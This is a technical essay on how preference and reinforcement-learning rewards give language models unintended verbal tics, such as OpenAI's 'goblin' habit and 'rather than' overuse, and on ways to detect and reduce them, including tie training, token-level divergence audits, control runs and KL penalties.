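OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an audit run only after a habit had reached users. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

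The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis showed that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation) included a request for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

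The system prompt explained some of this, but the habit had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI looked at the training rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

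This comparison shows only a correlation. Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing the goblin with a plainer metaphor and scoring the answer again would have shown whether the goblin itself raised the score, but OpenAI reports no such test. It also doesn't report how much higher the outputs with creatures scored.

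Training applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit also appeared without the prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The absolute numbers could still be very different. For example, if mentions doubled in both conditions, they might have gone from 10 to 20 per thousand responses with the prompt and from 0.1 to 0.2 without it.

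OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training and that reused data then reinforced it. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contained the tic. The model therefore produced the tic more often in later training, and some of those outputs went into the supervised fine-tuning data. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

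OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex against mentioning them.

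The parallel rise and the contaminated data fit OpenAI's account well, but the company reports no training run without the Nerdy reward. The case therefore doesn't establish how much of the spread came from shared parameters during reinforcement learning and how much from the reused outputs. Trainers can more easily prevent spread through reused outputs, because they can search the text for a known tic before training on it again.

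### "Rather than" in research papers

Overuse of a word like "goblin" is easy to detect because the word is easy to count and has few legitimate uses in most answers. It is harder to detect with ordinary constructions such as "rather than". *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that phrase appears in papers on natural language processing. Its rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 per 1,000 words in 4,744 papers from 2019 to 0.993 in 1,821 papers from 2026. Some models use it even more often. When the researchers gave GPT-6-sol the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019 and had it write the papers, it used the phrase 1.98 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 in the originals. The rate for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was 0.08.

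Two of the researchers labelled individual uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing the source. The first found 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying, and the second found 0% and 8.3%. They seldom agreed on which ones. But because the phrase is now so frequent, the researchers estimate that 51% of 2026 papers contain a use that annoys the first researcher and 42% contain one that annoys the second. A whole-response reward can easily miss this problem, since a phrase may look careful in one response and become annoying only when it recurs across many.

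To find out where the habit comes from, the researchers first looked at four open preference datasets and estimated how "rather than" was associated with the odds that a response was chosen, controlling for length. The odds ratio was 1.37 in HelpSteer2 and 1.24 in HelpSteer3, where people chose between responses. It was 1.09 in the data for Tülu 3 and 0.99 in UltraFeedback, where GPT models judged. For two otherwise evenly matched responses, a ratio of 1.37 means that the one with the phrase wins about 58% of the time, and 1.09 means about 52%. These are correlations, and responses with the phrase may differ in other ways that raters like.

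Zamaraeva and colleagues then took 424 sentences from the papers and made two more versions of each, one with the "rather than" clause deleted and one with a neutral clause of the same length in its place. Four open reward models scored all three versions.

| Reward model | Gain from the "rather than" clause | Gain from a neutral clause of equal length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
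| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

Both gains are relative to the version with the clause deleted. Between 54% and 70% of the apparent preference for "rather than" was a preference for more text there, so an audit that only deleted the clause would have exaggerated the effect two- or threefold. The remaining preference is causal evidence about the score, but each sentence had only one replacement clause, so the effect might come from the original clause's content rather than its contrastive form. All four reward models also belong to one family, Skywork-Reward-V2. For sentences from 2019 papers, only two of the four scored the original clearly higher than the neutral version.

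Another test was possible because the developers of the UltraFeedback dataset had randomly assigned each response a principle, such as helpfulness or honesty, and put it in the system prompt. Compared with models told to be helpful, models told to be honest had 1.15 times the odds of using "rather than" and 0.68 times the odds of using "not only ... but". Because the assignment was random, these differences are effects of the instruction. Training a model to be honest may have different effects from instructing it to be honest.

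The most direct evidence about training suggests otherwise. Tülu 3 8B is an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The researchers had each checkpoint write papers from the same titles and abstracts. For 45 papers from 2019, the rate of "rather than" per 1,000 words was 0.04 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.09 after DPO and 0.04 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For 46 papers from 2026, the rates were 0.44, 0.22 and 0.21. Neither later stage produced a lasting increase, although the preference data for Tülu 3 slightly favoured the phrase. The counts are small (in the 2019 set, three to six papers per checkpoint contained the phrase), so they can't rule out a modest effect.

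A preference for a feature in the data or the reward model is therefore a reason to watch that feature during training, but only weak evidence that the trained model will overuse it. The researchers suspect that commercial models have higher rates because of their preference data and objectives, but those are not public.

Suppressing one phrase at a time may leave similar phrases in place or even make them more common. When GPT-6-sol revised its own papers in response to a review, it used "rather than" less, but its rate of "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77 per 1,000 words for the 2019 titles. It seldom replaced one directly with the other within a sentence, so this is a shift in the overall rates. An audit should include close alternatives to the feature it targets.

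### Overused words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human raters favour words such as "delve" and "intricate", which had already drawn attention. To find candidate words, they first cut 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, the base model and the post-trained Instruct model, write the second halves. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct model's. Of 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more frequent in the Instruct model's text than in the real second halves. This is an easy way to build a candidate list, but it cannot isolate the effect of preference training, because the Instruct model had also been through instruction tuning and safety training.

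The researchers had the Instruct model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They picked 30 pairs of versions similar in length, one with many of the listed words and one with few. They recruited 400 people from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 ratings after removing careless ones. Raters chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

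The researchers report this as highly significant, but their test treats every rating as independent. Their second model, which allows for repeated ratings by the same person and of the same pair, also gives an estimate of 52.4%. The reported statistics imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an even split is within the margin of error. The preference might have been expected to be strongest in pairs where the wordier version used "nuanced", but raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because the word had become conspicuous.

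The two versions in a pair were separate texts, so other differences between them may have influenced the raters. Juzek and Ward also did not train a model on the ratings. The experiment makes it plausible that a slight preference for certain words enters the data, but it doesn't show that this preference caused the large increases in the Instruct model.

### What DPO learns from an incidental feature

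How far a slight preference carries depends on what else in the data predicts the choice. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work this out for DPO in a simplified, log-linear model:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers describing the response, and $\theta$ holds one weight for each. Core features, such as a correct date, determine how good the response is. Incidental features, such as the closing phrase, do not. For each pair, let $\Delta$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. DPO then amounts to a logistic regression on $\Delta$. As long as the differences in score stay small, training settles where

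$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]\,\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]$$

with $\tilde\theta$ the change in the weights from the reference model. For one core feature $c$ and one incidental feature $s$, the solution for the incidental weight is

$$\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_s]-\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c\Delta_s]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_s^2]-\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c\Delta_s]^2}$$

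The first product in the numerator contains the mean difference $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_s]$, which is positive if chosen responses have the phrase more often. The second product is the leakage term, which is non-zero if the phrase and the right date tend to occur in the same response. DPO gives the phrase some weight unless the two products are equal. These averages depend on the data source, so collecting more pairs from that source only makes the estimate of the same weight more precise.

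Suppose the dates differ in half the pairs, and the response with the right date wins 80% of those. In the other half the dates match, only one response has the closing phrase, and that response wins 60% of the time. The mean difference is 0.3 for the date and 0.1 for the phrase, the mean squared difference is 0.5 for both, and there is no leakage. The date gets a weight of $1.2/\beta$ and the phrase gets $0.4/\beta$, a third as much. Ten times as many pairs with the same proportions would give the same weights.

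The two products are equal when annotators care only about the date and the phrase merely accompanies right dates more often than wrong ones. Chosen responses then contain the phrase more often, but the leakage term cancels the mean difference, so the phrase's final weight is zero. The phrase still gains weight at first, because the first update is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[\Delta]$ alone, and a run that stops early can keep some of that weight. At the end of full training, the phrase has weight only if it helps predict choices beyond what the date already predicts. A real model recognizes correct dates imperfectly, so the phrase can probably also stand in for part of the date's signal.

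Moya and colleagues count reliance on an incidental feature as harmful when the feature's relation to quality changes after training. They tested this with a language model that chose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and three other attributes were only correlated with quality in the training data. A model trained with ordinary DPO ranked 92% of new pairs correctly when the correlation held, 74% when it disappeared and 64% when it was reversed. But overusing a pet phrase can do harm even if nothing about the prompts has changed, because it can annoy readers.

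### Ties

The same analysis suggests ties as a remedy. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ only in incidental features, with one labelled as chosen at random. Over many ties, an incidental feature appears in the chosen response as often as in the rejected one. Ties therefore add nothing to the mean difference, but they increase $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_s^2]$, which is in the denominator.

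In the example above, suppose the trainer adds one tie for every ordinary pair, and each tie consists of two right answers, only one of which has the closing phrase. Among pairs that differ only in the phrase, the response with the phrase used to win 60% of the time and now wins 53%. The phrase's weight falls from $0.4/\beta$ to about $0.13/\beta$ while the date's weight stays at $1.2/\beta$, whereas ordinary regularization would shrink both.

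On the hotel task, adding ties left accuracy at 92% when the correlation held. It raised accuracy from 74% to 83% when the correlation disappeared and from 64% to 87% when it was reversed. In a small neural network trained on artificial features, accuracy under a reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70%. These experiments changed the training data and measured the resulting model, so they show that the change in data caused the gains within these artificial tasks.

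Outside such tasks, someone has to decide that two responses are equally good, and Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct ties at scale. A comment under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about the work, raises the case where the only available judge is an imperfect proxy for quality. The reply concedes that ties cannot improve a model beyond that judge's standard, but they can still reduce the model's reliance on cruder proxies that differ between tied responses.

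Ties also vary in how much they help. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, derive the gradient of a tie, averaged over both labels:

$$g=\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,d$$

The vector $d$ is the difference in incidental features between the two responses, and the margin $m$ is the difference between the implicit scores a DPO-trained model gives them. If the model scores them equally, $m$ is zero and the tie has no effect. For the same $d$, a tie with a margin of 2 pushes about 7.6 times as hard as one with a margin of 0.2.

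The resulting procedure is to train the model once on the ordinary pairs, compute the margin of every candidate tie, add the ties with the largest absolute margins to the training data, and train again from the start. Computing the margins requires only running the trained model and the reference model on the ties. The researchers also tested a rule that needs more computation, which uses gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate how each tie would change the model's overall reliance on incidental features. Selecting ties by margin did about as well in most settings and slightly better in one.

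They tried both rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with the correlation reversed at test time. On a hotel task, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen by margin and 74.6% with 500 random ones. A second task paired safe and unsafe responses, with emojis inserted so that the safe response usually had more of them in training. The corresponding accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%. The advantage of choosing by margin shrinks as more of the pool is selected, so selection mainly saves computation. In both tasks, the researchers knew the incidental feature and could remove or replace it without changing the content, which is easy with emojis but much harder with a tone of voice.

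### When the author of a response predicts its label

Some methods of building preference data create a large mean difference by design. One inexpensive recipe takes two models from the same family and always labels the larger model's response as chosen. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show what this does to an incidental feature that the larger model's responses have with probability $p_c$ and the smaller model's with probability $p_r$. A classifier that sees nothing but the feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

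$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model ends 90% of its answers with "I hope this helps" and the smaller one 30%, the phrase alone identifies the chosen answer 80% of the time. The gap $p_c-p_r$ is also the mean difference in the DPO analysis. With many generating models and a judge that scores only quality, a model that uses the phrase often will sometimes produce the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one, so the gap mostly averages out. Some gap will remain if better models use the phrase more.

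In pairs of responses from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was the longer one 82% of the time, compared with 55% in a dataset built using many models and a judge. Two pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such length bias, but on mathematics problems, formatting revealed which model had written a response. The researchers trained a classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly selected chosen response above a randomly selected rejected one, was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. Such a classifier is a useful audit because it requires neither a list of suspect phrases nor a reward model.

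Training on such data worked poorly. OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score over four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points when it was trained on the original data, which used many generators and a judge, but fell by 0.1 points when it was trained on data from single pairs. Models trained on single pairs still learned to tell chosen from rejected responses more accurately, which suggests that they had learned to recognise which model wrote each response. When Curci and colleagues drew the responses from nine models, still without a judge, three of the four trained models had higher average scores than with single pairs, and one of them gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. They did not manipulate the formatting itself, so the evidence that formatting caused the poor results is indirect.

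Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, faced an extreme version of this problem. They wanted a model to answer questions about documents it had recently been trained on, so they used a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In one of their datasets, about two thirds of the model's answers were factually correct. In those cases the two responses differed only in style, so ordinary DPO trained the model away from correct answers because of their wording.

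Their method turns these pairs into a counterweight. A judge model decides whether each rejected answer is factually wrong. If it is, DPO proceeds as usual. If it is right, the method swaps the labels and gives the pair the weight

$$w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs with a factual error. With $p=1/3$, the weight is ½. Out of three pairs, one pushes towards the reference style with weight 1 and two push against it with weight ½ each, so the pushes cancel. Random labels on the same pairs would only dilute the preference for that style. The cancellation holds exactly only at the start of training and only if the difference in style is the same in all pairs. It also removes just the mean difference, so leakage can remain if style and factual accuracy go together within the pairs.

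On QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions that the model had to answer from memory, accuracy before preference training was 56.2%. The best checkpoint reached 59.2% with the style-debiased loss and 56.0% with ordinary DPO at the same learning rate. Correcting only for length gave 57.3%. On AToKE, which asks about facts that changed over time, ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, while the style-debiased loss raised it to 98.2%. That result comes from a single training run, but the same pattern held for two other base models.

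The researchers credit the swapped labels for the gain on QuALITY, because accuracy was only 55.8% when they left out the style-only pairs. But that run used a higher learning rate. At that rate, the full method reached 56.6%, and the 0.8-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. The comparison with ordinary DPO is the stronger evidence.

The correction also affected tokens that nobody had judged. Swapping the labels lowers the probability of the special token that ends the reference answer. Since most pairs had swapped labels, the model learned not to stop and repeated itself endlessly. Yamamoto and Kawahara fixed most of this by leaving the end token out of the loss, but 2.8% of responses still reached the length limit at the best checkpoint, and 14% did by the end of training.

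## Measuring which tokens changed

An audit of the reward only suggests which features a model may pick up. After training, the trainer can examine the model directly by comparing its probabilities with the reference model's at every token of the same text.

### Comparing two models on the same text

The trainer first samples responses to a few hundred prompts and keeps those texts fixed. Someone marks the judged span in each response before seeing any results. The trainer then runs both models on every response without generating new text. At each position, each model produces a probability distribution for the next token based on the same preceding tokens, and the trainer computes how far apart the two distributions are. Finally, the trainer averages these differences separately over judged and unjudged tokens.

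The texts have to stay fixed because a model's predictions depend on the preceding words. If each model wrote its own response, the two texts would soon differ, and a later difference in probability might come only from that difference in wording.

KL divergence would work here, but researchers often prefer the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

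$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Swapping $P$ and $Q$ doesn't change the value. It also can't exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. It stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability and the other doesn't, which often happens when software stores only the most likely tokens. The value can be read as the average information that a single token, drawn from one of the two models at random, gives about which model it came from.

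In the Eiffel Tower example, training raised the probability of the closing phrase from 0.5 to 0.9, a JS divergence of 0.102, and that of "1889" from 0.9 to 0.98, a divergence of 0.015. If nothing else changed, the average divergence is 0.002 over the seven judged tokens and 0.015 over the seven unjudged ones. The trainer would conclude that most of the change fell outside the judged span.

### Sparse changes after mathematics training

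*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, is the most detailed study of this kind. It compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. One was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and lets a token's probability rise further in each update. The other was trained with SimpleRL, a more conservative GRPO recipe. The comparison used the trained models' own solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with 32 solutions per problem.

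More than 83% of positions had a divergence near zero after DAPO, and more than 98% did after SimpleRL. Average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The researchers think the rise at the end came from training adjusting how the model formatted its answer and when it stopped. Individual responses also had isolated peaks throughout.

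Even where the divergence exceeded 0.1, training mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. The trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of these cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

The same base model trained with SFT changed at many more positions, and throughout the response. But it was trained on 42,000 responses distilled from another model, DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

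Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, made a closer comparison by training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems with GRPO and with SFT. GRPO rewarded the model for correct answers, while SFT trained it to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. On MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 after GRPO and 0.372 after one version of SFT. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283.

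When asked for a resignation email, the GRPO model produced 14 tokens whose rank differed from that in the base model, including "Write" and "Res". A second SFT model, trained on solutions with long written reasoning, produced 158 such tokens, many of them words like "Wait" and "Hmm". Each count comes from a single response, and the SFT model probably wrote much more text. The SFT models also learned from another model's writing, while the GRPO model learned from its own, so the source of the text may explain as much of the gap as the use of a reward.

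Training with a reward also does not guarantee that only a few tokens will change. *Rebellious Student* (2026) applied the same cut-off of 0.1 to several reinforcement learning methods. GRPO stayed close to the base model at most positions, but RLRT, a method meant to encourage exploration, changed far more positions and often raised the probability of tokens that were unlikely under the base model.

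Even when few tokens change, the changes may fall outside the judged span, which here excludes all the working. In the DAPO model's solutions, the most changed positions often held function words and words that organize reasoning, while numerals and operators were common among the tokens that had barely changed. Most of the change therefore probably fell on unjudged tokens. The divergences alone don't show whether it was useful.

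We also can't identify the changed tokens by the word alone. "The" was one of the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet most occurrences of "the" had hardly changed.

### Swapping tokens between the models

Meng and colleagues tested whether the changed positions mattered by having the two models write a solution together. In the forward version, the base model writes. Before each token, the software computes the JS divergence between the two models, and if it exceeds a threshold (between 0.03 and 0.1 for the Qwen2.5-32B models), the trained model chooses that token instead. The base model then continues from the new text. In the reverse version, the trained model writes and the base model chooses the tokens at high-divergence positions.

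The researchers also capped the number of swaps, and the first model finished the solution alone once it reached the cap. The table shows how many swaps it took on AIME 2024 to roughly match the other model's accuracy, excluding swaps where both models would have produced the same token.

| Training method | Model writing most tokens | Tokens swapped per solution | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
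|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On AIME 2025, swapping in 13 tokens from the SimpleRL model raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the 12.7% the SimpleRL model reached alone. In general, accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the gains seem to depend on many small changes.

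A few tokens can have such large effects because all later tokens depend on them. A solution that opens with a different method may differ in every line, even if both models would continue that opening in the same way. Low divergence late in a response therefore shows only that the two models would continue that text in similar ways, and they might still have produced different endings if each had started from the prompt.

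This is the best evidence that training on a whole-response reward can be selective. A small share of token choices accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy, even though every token in a solution received the same advantage. But the experiment swaps every token above the threshold, in order, and measures only accuracy. Some of the 38 tokens may have contributed nothing to the gain, and could, for example, have changed only the tone.

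A trainer looking for collateral drift could adapt the reverse version by swapping back only the changed tokens of one kind, such as closing phrases. If the reward stays the same, those changes weren't needed to earn it. Reading the tokens is a poor substitute for this test, because many of the base model's replacements looked reasonable and even interchangeable with the originals, but together they ruined the solutions.

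### Little evidence after RLHF and DPO

The same measurements would be more informative about changes in unjudged behaviour if they were made after preference training, because a reward model may score tone directly. Few such measurements exist, and none of those described here separates judged spans from unjudged tokens.

The closest study, *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), compared a Llama 3 model trained with several rounds of DPO with its own SFT checkpoint, using 1,000 instructions from each of two datasets of general requests. The KL divergence between the two models was high for the first tokens and then fell steeply. The study also tested a form of token swapping, in which the DPO model generated the tokens where the divergence exceeded a threshold and the SFT model generated the rest. For a given total divergence, this scored higher on a reward model than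 blending the two models equally at every position.

Preference training can thus also concentrate its useful changes at some positions, if "useful" means raising the reward model's score. But a reward model may score responses higher for containing a pet phrase, and the phrase would then also count as useful in the swap. An accuracy check is less prone to this problem.

Qi and colleagues argue that the changes are concentrated early in the response because the preference information is there. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on only the first half of each response, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, rose from 21.5% to 25.2%. Training on full responses gave 24.9%, so the second halves plausibly added little in that dataset. However, position only roughly indicates which text was judged, since an opening contains greetings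 as well as facts.

An older comparison found changes mainly in style. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 queries and checked how the base model ranked each token in the answers. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Most of the rest were stylistic words such as "Thank" and "However", or parts of refusals and safety warnings.

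Llama-2-chat had been through both SFT and RLHF, so these shifts can't be attributed to the reward alone. Two models trained only with SFT also had few shifted tokens, many of them the same words. Using the checkpoint from immediately before preference training as the reference model would isolate the effect of the reward.

The timing of the measurement matters as well. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, followed individual tokens through DPO training with a cheaper measure, which needs only each model's probability for the token that is actually in the text:

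$$\hat r_t=\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The tokens with the largest values early in training overlapped by only 56% with those with the largest values late in training. Earlier work had found large values on punctuation and line breaks, which would look like collateral drift. Zhao and colleagues suspect those values reflect noise from early in training. If so, measuring a single early checkpoint could overstate how much drift remains at the end.

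### What the divergences miss

A histogram of divergences can hide exactly the kind of habit that users notice. Suppose that a model can either add a closing phrase or stop, and training triples the probability of the phrase from 10% to 30%. With natural logarithms, the JS divergence is

$$\tfrac12\Big(0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2}+0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.8}\Big)+\tfrac12\Big(0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.2}+0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.8}\Big)\approx 0.032$$

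This is well below the 0.1 cut-off that Meng and colleagues used for high divergence. If the phrase instead rises from 1% to 3%, the divergence is 0.0027, which is below even their 0.01 cut-off for barely changed tokens, so a histogram shows it as no change. But a model that writes a million responses a day would use the phrase 30,000 times a day, up from 10,000.

The share of changed positions makes the habit look even smaller. The two models differ only at the position where the phrase begins, because both are nearly certain of the later words once it has begun. In a 300-token response, that is one position in 300.

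A single word that can appear almost anywhere is even harder to detect. If its probability rises from 0.001% to 0.003% at each of 300 positions, the share of responses containing it rises from about 0.3% to 0.9%, but the divergence at each position is only about 0.000003.

Truncating the distributions can hide more of the change. For most of their figures, Meng and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens that together reached 70% probability, because the models had also generated text that way. When the probability of the closing phrase rises from 10% to 30%, stopping has at least 70% probability both before and after, so it is the only option kept. The truncated distributions are therefore identical, and the divergence between them is zero.

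Truncation can also exaggerate a change. If the probability of stopping falls from 72% to 68%, the phrase enters the truncated distribution, and the measured divergence is 0.13 instead of the roughly 0.001 that the full distributions would give. The researchers repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions and again found that most positions were near zero, so their main result doesn't depend on truncation. The full distribution is still safer for finding a rare habit.

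Word counts are therefore also necessary, like those that eventually revealed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. With 1,000 responses from each model, a phrase that rises from 1% to 3% of responses would appear in about 10 responses from one model and 30 from the other, a difference of about three times its standard error. If the trainer compares every word and short phrase instead of a prepared list, some will differ this much by chance, so the trainer needs a fresh set of responses to confirm the candidates.

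The phrase may appear more often only because more of the dates are correct, so the trainer should also compare the two models' probabilities for the phrase after the same correct date.

### Control runs

A divergence can't be negative, so random changes don't cancel out when divergences are averaged. Suppose chance moves the probability of the closing phrase from 50% to 60% in one training run and from 50% to 40% in another. The average change in probability is zero, but both runs have a divergence of 0.005 at that position. A positive average divergence on unjudged tokens therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward favoured anything there.

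The first control is to repeat the training with other random seeds, which change the order of the prompts and the sampled responses. Changes in the same direction in most runs point to a systematic cause, while changes that differ from run to run are probably noise. The trainer should compare signed changes across the runs, such as the change in the phrase's probability or in its rate per thousand responses, because the divergence doesn't show whether the phrase became more or less common.

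A second control, a run with shuffled rewards, tests whether the content of the reward caused the change. Repeated runs can't show this, because another part of the training procedure could push every run the same way. In GRPO, the trainer scores each group of responses as usual, then reassigns the scores at random within the group. The scores keep a realistic size and spread but no longer depend on what the responses contain. In DPO, the equivalent is to pick at random which response in each pair is labelled as chosen.

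If unjudged tokens have an average divergence of 0.004 after normal training and 0.003 after training with shuffled rewards, noise or the procedure could account for most of the change. If the divergence after shuffled training is only 0.0005, the reward is the more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because a model trained on shuffled rewards doesn't improve, and its responses soon differ from those of a normally trained model. Several shuffled runs are better than one, for the same reason as with seeds. Meng and colleagues do not appear to have used either control for their divergences, so it is unclear how much of the change they measured would recur in another run.

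Judged and unjudged tokens may also differ in how easily they change. Zhao and colleagues found that $\hat r_t$ fluctuated more between checkpoints where the reference model was less certain of the next token (rank correlation 0.86). It may therefore fluctuate more when the model chooses between several closing phrases than when it gives a well-known date, even if the reward affects neither. A fair comparison matches judged and unjudged tokens by the reference model's uncertainty and by their position in the response.

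Finally, the texts should come from both models. If the reference model often gave a long safety warning and training removed it, the trained model's responses would show the change where the warning used to begin. But few of them would contain a warning, so they would give little evidence of how the trained model now continues one. The reference model's responses would supply the warnings needed to measure this.

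There is also a mathematical reason to use both. Meng and colleagues prove that the JS divergence between two models' complete responses is a sum over positions, averaged over an equal mixture of texts from the two models. Each term is a weighted JS divergence, with weights that depend on how likely each model was to write the preceding text. Ordinary JS divergences measured at each position on one model's texts do not add up to this total.

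## Setting a KL penalty against the reference model

Trainers can also use the divergence from the reference model during training, by subtracting it from the reward. For a prompt $x$, training then maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much a given divergence reduces the reward. Lambert notes that most RLHF implementations include this penalty, usually with the instruction-tuned model as the reference. Its main purpose is to stop over-optimization, in which optimizing for the reward leads a model to repeat itself, switch languages or fill its answers with special characters.

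Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, the penalty splits into one term per token:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose training has raised the probability of "I hope this helps" from 0.5 to 0.9. An answer with the phrase then adds $\ln(0.9/0.5)=0.59$ to the sum, and an answer that stops after the date adds $\ln(0.1/0.5)=-1.61$. The average is 0.37, the divergence calculated earlier for this choice. With $\beta=0.5$, the penalty for this change lowers the reward by an average of about 0.18 points per answer. An equal divergence in the choice of date would lower it by the same amount.

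### The ideal solution

If a model could take on any distribution at all, the best one would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve the first equation for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

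$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

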